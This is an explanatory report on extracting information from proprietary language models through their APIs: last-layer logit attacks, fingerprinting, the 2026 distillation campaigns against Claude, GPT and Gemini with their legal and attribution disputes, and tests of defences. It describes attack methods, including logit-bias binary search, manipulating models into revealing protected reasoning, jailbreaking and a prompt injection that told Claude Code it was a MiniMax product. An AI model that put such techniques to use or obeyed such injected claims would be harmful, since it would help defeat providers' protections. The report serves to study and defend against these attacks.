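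OpenAI asked them not to publish the size of the gpt-3.5 models, but another team was working on the same idea. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the estimate up. Open models of that width mostly have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about as many for each token. The guess of 4,096 is reasonable, but it assumes OpenAI followed common practice, and the raw measurement was more than 10% higher.

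### What OpenAI and Google changed

According to the first team's blog post of the same name, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, which OpenAI did by stopping the bias from affecting the log-probabilities its API returned. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

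These changes increase the number of queries the attack needs but don't prevent it. An attacker who can set a token's bias but can't see probabilities can use binary search to find the smallest bias that makes the model pick that token. The simplest version takes about ten queries per logit, and the best one Carlini and colleagues found takes 3.7, compared with a quarter of a query before the change. Finlayson and colleagues add that once anyone has collected a full set of columns, others can reuse it. They then need only about h logits from each new output to calculate the rest.

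Removing logit bias altogether would be a stronger fix, but customers would lose a useful feature. Carlini and colleagues also suggested that the owner widen W with extra columns as a decoy and feed them random noise. They used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide.

Tens of millions of queries that repeat the same short prompts with different biases should also be easy to recognise in a log. Carlini and colleagues mention this kind of detection but warn that attackers have often defeated earlier versions of it.

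### How much an attacker gains

The attack recovers some of the model's actual parameters, which training an imitation on its answers can't do, but the last layer doesn't work as a model on its own. If gpt-3.5-turbo had the 7 billion parameters that Finlayson and colleagues guessed, W would make up about 6% of them. The layers that do most of the computation remain hidden, and the method can't simply be repeated on the layer before, because a single non-linear step breaks the algebra. Carlini and colleagues said they saw no immediate practical consequences, and they left open whether attacks like theirs add anything to the threat from distillation, which yields a working model.

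A competitor mainly learns the model's width, which is a clue to its total size and running costs. Companies treat the width as a secret, as OpenAI's request shows, but it isn't much use without the training data and methods.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports that tables of logits over longer stretches of text also have an approximately low rank, and that the narrow last layer doesn't explain it. This doesn't expose the weights of the earlier layers, but it suggests that the regularity Carlini and colleagues used extends beyond the prediction of a single token.

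Finlayson and colleagues thought companies should consider leaving the leak unfixed. The set of mixtures that a model can produce works as a signature, because different models almost never share it. In their tests, it even distinguished versions of one model saved at different points in training. Customers could use it to check whether a provider has quietly replaced a model or is selling someone else's open model under another name.

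Anyone who extracts this signature can forge it by producing fake outputs that fit. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes one that is much harder to forge. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, which puts all hidden vectors on a sphere. W stretches that sphere into an ellipse with many dimensions, and a single full set of scores is enough to check whether it lies on a given model's ellipse. Recovering the ellipse from outside takes a number of queries that grows slightly faster than h³ and computing time that grows with h⁶. For h = 4,096, h⁶ is about 5 × 10²¹. The researchers recovered the ellipse of a model with h = 64. An attacker would need the same ellipse to narrow G down to a rotation, so this difficulty also protects the rest of W. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model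 Signatures* (2026) finds that even the order of the scores identifies a model, though any change to the weights changes this signature completely.

### What current APIs still reveal

APIs now differ in how many probabilities they return. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, list GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude as giving none, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as giving the top five, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as giving the top 20. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 500 models, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities.

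Researchers disagree about whether the original attack still works against major providers. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's logit bias still let users find the log-probability of any token. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, say that the major providers have removed or restricted the feature and that the attack no longer applies. Both may be partly right, since a bias that no longer changes the reported probabilities can still change which token the model picks, which is enough for the slower search.

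Ellis and colleagues designed their own attack, NightVision, for an API that has no logit bias and returns only the log-probability of the token it has just produced. They send the model strange mixtures of symbols, such as emoji, Braille and Arabic letters, which make a large number of tokens almost equally likely to come next. They repeat the prompts until many of the same tokens have appeared after every one. They then put these tokens' log-probabilities in a table and estimate h from its singular values, as before.

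NightVision also measures how long the model takes to start answering. For long prompts, this time is roughly proportional to the number of layers times h times the square of the prompt's length. After calibrating this relationship on models with known architectures, NightVision can solve for the number of layers and then estimate the total number of parameters.

On 32 open models, the estimates of h were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of the number of layers and parameters were off by about 53% when the researchers supplied the correct h. The attack is also very expensive. It typically used around 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as Carlini and colleagues' method, which would cost $40,000 at ten cents per million tokens. The researchers ran all the target models themselves, and none had more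 than 30 billion parameters. Response times on a busy commercial service would vary far more, so the attack remains unproven on such services.

An attacker may be able to estimate a model's size from its text answers alone, even if the company stops returning log-probabilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 1,400 questions about obscure facts, such as the exact year a little-known organisation was founded. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and larger models can store more. Comparing a model's score with those of open models of known size gives an estimate of its parameter count. The estimate could be misleading if a company trained its model on unusually many or few obscure facts.

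Customers can also use the remaining log-probabilities to check whether a provider has changed its model. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and compared the average log-probabilities over time. In their tests on open models, this method could detect a change as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with at least $146 for the other methods they tested.

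### Identifying the model behind an application

Many companies build their assistants on another company's model without naming it. Identifying the model, often down to the version, is called fingerprinting. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes a fingerprint, which comes from a model's natural behavior, from a watermark, which its developer adds on purpose.

A tool called LLMmap can identify the model behind an application from ordinary text. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), it sends the application eight prepared questions and passes the answers to a separate model trained to recognise which language model wrote them. Other researchers have identified which of 14 candidate models was behind a web-browsing agent, using only the actions and timings that a website recorded.

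Fingerprinting can make an attack easier, even though it doesn't copy anything. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) points out that an attacker who knows which model an application uses can choose attacks that exploit that model's particular weaknesses. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can download them and use them as a surrogate, though any further training or hidden instructions the company has added would make the surrogate less accurate.

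Eight questions are also much harder to notice than the millions of queries needed to measure h. The same paper proposes having a second language model rewrite every answer to keep its meaning but remove the recognisable habits, which means running another model for each reply. Defenders can use fingerprinting too. *Say Shibboleth* applies it to AI agents that attack computer systems, using decoy services whose requirements lead the agent to reveal its model and surrounding software.

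## The distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT and Gemini

Distillation produces a working model that contains none of the original's weights, whereas the last-layer attack gave Carlini and colleagues exact weights but no working model. During 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each reported that outsiders had sent their models large numbers of requests to copy their capabilities. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of making the practice the core of their AI development. The accusers have published counts and descriptions but little of the underlying evidence.

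### How one model learns from another's answers

A company that wants to copy a skill first chooses prompts that call for it, such as thousands of programming tasks. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers. It then fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the pairs of prompts and answers. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples, and here it adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

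L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p_θ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the student assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The loss is about 3.2, and most of it comes from the second token. If training raises that token's probability to 0.4, the loss falls to about 1.8. After training on enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

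The formula uses only the teacher's text, so hiding log-probabilities doesn't prevent this kind of copying.

A student model learns more from answers that include the reasoning. If the teacher model answers "17 × 6" by writing that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42 before giving 102, the student sees a method as well as the result. Some developers therefore show customers only a summary of the reasoning trace, or none of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek worked around this by prompting Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Reasoning written afterwards in this way is plausible, but it may differ from the trace Claude would have produced while solving the problem.

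A stronger model can also act as a grader. The student attempts a task several times, the stronger model scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The student learns from its own outputs, so it doesn't have to copy the stronger model's. If four attempts score 9, 6, 5 and 4, the average is 6, so a simple version of the method makes the first attempt more likely, leaves the second unchanged and makes the other two less likely.

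A student model can learn more from its own attempts than from imitation. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student that could consult a stronger model during training but not in the final test. The student's average success rate across five types of task was 59.8% when training scored its own attempts, using the consultations as a reference, and 55.4% when it learned to imitate the consulted responses. With the consultations but without this training step, it reached 47.5%.

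An attacker can also copy the grader. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score answers one at a time, then converted the scores into comparisons. For example, three answers with scores of 8, 5 and 3 give three pairs and a full ranking without any further queries. With around 2,000 queries or fewer, their copies reached up to 87.0% accuracy at choosing between two answers and 73.3% at giving a score. An attacker with a good enough copy can use it to grade millions of attempts without the original model's owner seeing any of them.

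### What the three developers reported

Anthropic reported on 23 February 2026 that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Stated grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading | request metadata traced to specific researchers |
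| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision | metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use | metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek's much smaller campaign used Claude as a grader and asked it to rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents, in forms acceptable to Chinese censors. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the rewrites to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects.

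Around the same time, Google described a smaller campaign in which someone sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive advantage. OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek was copying American models by disguised means. Just Security, a website on law and national security, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models".

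OpenAI published its most detailed report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. The company says it traced the first activity to early July and that the operators were after protected reasoning traces, which customers aren't supposed to see. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models until the models reproduced the reasoning in readable form. They didn't break the encryption or enter a database.

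On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the number of suspicious users had risen to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and fixed the flaw. It also said other developers' models had the same weakness.

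These figures measure different things. Anthropic counted exchanges over a campaign whose length it didn't publish, while OpenAI's figure of 16,000 requests covers two days. An exchange with an agent may be a single step in a longer task, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could represent far fewer tasks.

### Why limits on single accounts miss a campaign

Anthropic's totals come to about 670 exchanges per account. Someone who asks Claude 20 questions every working day would reach that number in under seven weeks. During OpenAI's two peak days, the average suspicious user sent four requests, fewer than many casual users send in an hour. A request limit low enough to stop that user would have been too strict for ordinary customers.

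Some accounts were much busier than average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. A per-account limit might have caught them, but Moonshot could have bought more accounts.

Such accounts are easy to buy because commercial resellers maintain large networks of them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. The networks also spread their traffic across cloud platforms that offer the same models, so some of the records are on another company's systems.

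Comparing records across accounts can reveal patterns that are hard to see in any one account. Sorted by account, the requests at OpenAI's peak look like 4,000 people asking four questions each, but grouping them by form shows 16,000 similar requests in two days. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to be an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anyone might send that once, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times.

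An operator can make these comparisons only if it stores the account, time, payment method and network address for each request, and enough of the text to recognise a repeated template. Diao and colleagues warn against monitoring accounts separately, and their warning applies to these campaigns. A university class working on one assignment might also send hundreds of similar requests in an evening, so similarity doesn't prove distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, therefore combines protection of individual requests with the investigation of whole campaigns.

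### What the US government alleged

The White House took up the companies' complaints in April. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memo, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*, the government planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

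Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, a few days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He didn't say in the post what the information was.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

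The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, called "transfer stations", which get around the American companies' geographic restrictions and make requests harder to trace. The Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Their software switched to another route when one was blocked, and checked whether the American companies had started to degrade the answers. MiniMax also used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it was a MiniMax product.

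The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. These signs are better for detecting shared subscriptions than a campaign of four requests per user. The agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records to detect dispersed campaigns. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers.

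### Checking the advisory's dates

The advisory gives few details that outsiders can check, but it names the models that the agencies say each company copied. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| American model on the DeepSeek list | Release |
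|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 or April 2025, depending on which model this means |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano" (presumably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

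At least nine of the twelve came out after the original R1, so they can't have helped train it. DeepSeek published later versions of both models, including V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 at the end of that year. If the agencies meant those versions too, the list could be right, but the period they give is still wrong, because the last three American models appeared after mid-2025.

The other lists have similar problems. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro about three weeks after M2 came out, so the claim fits only later versions of M2. Moonshot's list of 18 entries includes one Google model twice, as "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image". It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so anyone can run it on their own computers and train on its answers without a fraudulent account.

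These errors don't clear the companies. GPT-4o was available before either DeepSeek model, and OpenAI had made its own complaint about DeepSeek. Someone seems to have compiled the lists by taking model names from records of requests and attaching them to the best-known Chinese models. If so, the lists may be good evidence that the companies used these American models, but weak evidence of which Chinese models they trained on the answers.

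Some of the coding traffic that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax could have come from staff who wanted help with their own work, not from distillation. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its programming. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, but it hasn't published data that would let anyone else check this.

OpenAI's attribution has less support. OpenAI says that people working on behalf of Moonshot ran a "core cluster" of the July activity, but that it doesn't know whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this and declined to give CyberScoop more information "for security reasons". This is understandable, since publishing evidence might help the next campaign avoid detection, but without it readers have to trust OpenAI's claim about Moonshot.

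Two rival developers and the US government have now accused Moonshot, which is stronger evidence than an accusation from a single source. These sources aren't fully independent, because the agencies probably relied at least partly on the companies' records. Anthropic also uses its report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the companies it accuses. But Anthropic's claim to have traced accounts to named researchers is specific, and an independent auditor could check it without making the records public.

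### How Moonshot and the Chinese government replied

Li (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, denied on 21 July the accusation that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. Huang attributed its performance to changes in design and training, including a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. He said it achieved with 20 trillion tokens of training data what would normally take 40 trillion.

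This may all be true, but a company can invent a better architecture and still fine-tune the finished model on Claude's answers. Denying that K3 is a copy doesn't rule out such fine-tuning.

The second reply was about timing. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that after Kratsios's post, the Moonshot employee Randy Xia wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness record. But Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, more than five weeks before K3 appeared. That is too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but probably long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in the last stage of training. Xia's objection is therefore much weaker against Kratsios's actual claim, that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of"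 K3, than against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly out of Fable.

China's Ministry of Commerce also pointed to the short time between releases. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated 27 July, said that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also accused the US of a double standard. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers outside the Chinese government also raised the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

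### Whether distillation is theft

OWASP counts unauthorised cloning through an API as a form of model theft, and Google called the campaign against Gemini intellectual property theft. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that "theft" is the wrong legal term. Distillers log in and receive answers rather than breaking in and taking files, and it's hard to say which piece of the developer's property they have taken.

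Sokhansanj considers whether American copyright, patent or trade secret law protects models against distillation. Copyright could protect a model's code, but distillation doesn't copy code, and text that an AI system writes without enough human involvement has no copyright. Patents protect inventions, but training on answers doesn't by itself use a patented method. Trade secret law protects only what the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and ordinary answers go to anyone with an account.

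The best argument for a trade secret claim is that thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more than any normal customer. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an American appeals court allowed such a claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a public website. Sokhansanj thinks distillation is different because that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. He conceded in July that the position would change if distillers obtained full reasoning traces that the developer kept private, but said there was no evidence that they had.

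OpenAI's report two months later describes almost exactly that. If it's accurate, the operators obtained reasoning that OpenAI had encrypted, and encryption is a good example of a reasonable effort to keep something secret. Sokhansanj's argument still covers most of what Anthropic described, but it is no longer decisive for the July campaign. OpenAI would have to prove who was responsible, and its public statement doesn't do that.

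The developers and the US government object mainly to how and why the companies got the answers, and less to any breach of ownership. Anthropic complains mainly that the accounts were fraudulent and that the companies quickly and cheaply gained skills that others had paid to develop. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek had taken from American models.

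They accept that some distillation is legitimate. Kratsios said in July that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That concession was hard to avoid, since Elon Musk has testified in court that his company xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill each other's models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and media companies who say the developers trained on their work illegally.

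Sokhansanj agrees that the access is a problem and would make it the main target. Breaking a company's terms of service isn't usually a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Supreme Court decided in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that an improper purpose doesn't make permitted access illegal. Opening new accounts under false names after a ban is different, because it evades a barrier. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to log in to a public website.

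This approach is more convincing because it covers the false accounts that Anthropic and the agencies describe and doesn't require deciding who owns a model's answers. Calling the practice theft can also mislead readers about what happened. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks, which would be a different offence with different remedies. A court could still find theft where someone extracted encrypted reasoning.

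### How much capability a student gains

In 2023 the best-known answer was that student models gained very little. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the fine-tuned models about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of knowledge and problem-solving showed that they had mostly learned its confident style and had barely improved, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

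When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, or reasoning traces, generated by R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, while the same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error. Moonshot and MiniMax each had several times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek had examples, but those exchanges generally didn't include Claude's full reasoning traces, while DeepSeek had complete access to R1's.

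More recent tests used commercial teachers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The table gives the share of problems it then solved on two mathematics tests:

| Training | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
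| Gemini traces | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude traces | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT traces | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The gain on the school problems is very large, but the untrained model's score of 0.76% is so low that it may not have been answering in the form the test required. Part of the gain could then come from learning the format, which would make the result closer to the 2023 finding than it looks. On the harder problems, training on traces added only 1 to 5 percentage points beyond the gain from questions and answers. In the same experiments, the student model learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from full traces, but the summaries still helped, so showing customers a summary gives some protection at best.

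Larger students may also gain less. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained students of four sizes to match a teacher's outputs. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved by 4.30 points on olympiad mathematics and 3.66 on programming. The largest, with 8 billion, lost 1.03 points in mathematics and gained 0.61 in programming. All four students are far smaller than K3, and a strong student might still learn from an even stronger teacher. But the result suggests that percentages from very small models shouldn't be applied to large ones.

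By a rough estimate, the campaigns could have supplied only a small share of a model's training data. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens, about one part in 3,000 of the 20 trillion that Huang mentioned. Most of the information in a model like K3 must come from elsewhere. But a few billion well-chosen tokens can still matter a great deal in fine-tuning. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to change a model's abilities.

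Some of the accusers partly agree. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, attacked K3 but acknowledged that distillation couldn't account for its performance, according to Li. Kratsios conceded in his April memo that copied models don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also expected companies that depend on distillation to struggle as detection improves. These statements are hard to reconcile with the agencies' later claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development, unless the agencies mean that it saves time and money on work the companies could do anyway.

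Sokhansanj points out that, of the three companies, DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, yet it makes some of China's strongest models. This is suggestive, but the count includes only the Claude traffic that Anthropic detected. DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges. It also used Claude as a grader, and a score can be useful despite containing very little text.

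Anthropic's national security argument depends on the claim that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards, but the company offers no test of this. A student model can learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training examples include refusals, and a distiller can easily leave them out. Sokhansanj proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them, and whether open models that anyone can already download would give an attacker the same help.

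## Tests of defences against copying through an API

A model's owner can try to prevent distillation by looking for suspicious questions, or by changing or withholding part of the answers. The owner can also mark the answers so that a model trained on them can be identified later. Published tests of these defences are hard to compare because they use different models, questions and attacks. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tested ten defences under matched conditions. Most had little effect, and those that worked against one attack usually failed against another.

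### What the benchmark copied

In all six of the benchmark's attacks, the copier sees only the model's text. The simplest, SeqKD, fine-tunes a student model on the original's answers to a fixed list of questions. SODA uses the same list but trains the student to prefer the original's answers to its own. QEDKS starts with three questions and generates the other 997 from templates and earlier answers. Model Leeching keeps only the final answers, LoRD compares pairs of the student's attempts, and GAD trains a second model to tell the student's answers from the original's.

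The researchers ran all six attacks without defences, but they tested each defence against at most three of them: SeqKD, SODA and QEDKS. In the defence tests, the attacker had 1,000 queries to copy Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, into a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

There was little copying for the defences to prevent. On 508 multiple-choice questions, the small model agreed with the large one 27.8% of the time before any copying, 25.2% after SeqKD and 25.4% after SODA. Only QEDKS clearly raised agreement, to 46.7%. This may be due to its training rather than its questions, because the benchmark's settings adjusted the QEDKS student about 125 times, compared with about 31 for SeqKD, and made each step ten times as large. The students trained with SeqKD and SODA are weak evidence for or against any defence, because they showed so little copying to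 reduce. Real distillers have far more answers and presumably train for much longer.

### Recognising a copier's questions

A single question from a copier often looks ordinary. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore compare whole batches. Their detector, published in June, converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can measure how similar any two questions are. It then compares a new batch with past traffic from honest customers:

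D = S(new, new) + S(past, past) − 2 · S(new, past)

S is the average similarity between pairs of questions. Suppose half of customers' questions are about coding and half are about cooking, and two questions have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 if they don't. S(past, past) is then 0.5. For a new batch with the same mix, D is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. For a batch from a copier who asks only about coding, D is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the copier supplies 5% of the batch and honest customers supply the rest, D falls to 0.00125, 400 times smaller.

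The detector flags a batch when D exceeds a threshold set by comparing honest batches with each other, so the owner doesn't need examples of attacks. In tests on 14 combinations of attack and ordinary questions, with 1,500 questions per batch, it flagged every batch that came entirely from a copier. It flagged 93.7% of batches when 10% of the questions came from the copier, and 59.0% when 5% did. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest batches. A rival method flagged 70.5% of the batches with 5% of questions from the copier, but also 14.2% of the honest ones.

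The method assumes that copiers ask about different things from other customers. Shuze Liu and Yushun Dong worked on both this paper and the benchmark. In the benchmark, their detector caught all 20 batches from QEDKS and none of the 20 from SeqKD. The batches contained only 50 questions each, which makes a shift harder to see. But 80% of the questions available to SeqKD came from real conversations with chatbots, and if a copier's questions have the same mix as everyone else's, D stays close to zero however large the batch.

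The benchmark is even less informative about false alarms because it used only four honest batches. The detector flagged none of them, but this result would be unsurprising even if its true false-alarm rate were 30%.

### False alarms among a million accounts

Even a low rate of false flags matters because copiers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 99% of copiers but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It flags 990 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so banning every flagged account would remove about ten honest customers for each copier.

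Some honest customers will look especially suspicious. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out that OpenAI itself sells tools for authorised distillation.

A second check helps if it brings new evidence. Suppose the detector examines the flagged accounts again a week later. If its mistakes in the two weeks are independent, about 980 copiers and 100 honest customers remain flagged, so 91% of the flags are now correct. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a customer who tests a tutoring product by sending thousands of similar maths problems will look like a copier every week.

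Grouping accounts can make even a poor detector useful. Suppose copiers send so few requests per account that the detector flags only 20% of their accounts, along with 1% of honest ones. A single flag is then almost worthless, because only 200 of the roughly 10,200 flagged accounts belong to copiers. But the owner could group accounts that share a payment method and investigate any group of 50 with at least five flags. This would catch about 98% of copiers' groups and wrongly flag about one honest group in 7,000, again assuming the detector's mistakes are independent.

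Liu, Guo and Dong's false alarm rate of 0.3% is for batches of questions, so it can't be used in the calculation for accounts. A service that receives 15 million questions a day would fill 10,000 of their 1,500-question batches and get about 30 false alarms. Each alarm shows only that the mix of questions in a batch is unusual, and someone still has to work out which accounts are responsible.

### Answers that train a student badly

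The owner can also make the answers less useful for training. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) shifts these choices towards tokens that would make a model trained on the answers perform worse. It estimates which tokens would have this effect from the gradients of a stand-in for that model, and limits the shift to keep the answers mostly correct.

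The benchmark tested this method (ADS) along with DOGe, which trains a replacement for the model's last layer with the same aim, and Trace Rewriting, which rewrites the whole answer before the customer sees it. The table gives the students' average accuracy on six standard tests:

| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
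| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, for ADS against QEDKS, and in two cases the student did slightly better with the defence than without it. ADS had a much larger effect in its developers' tests. In a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the presenter reported that student accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% at a setting where the original model still got 80% right. The students in that test learned from worked mathematical solutions, whereas most of the benchmark's questions were general requests, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

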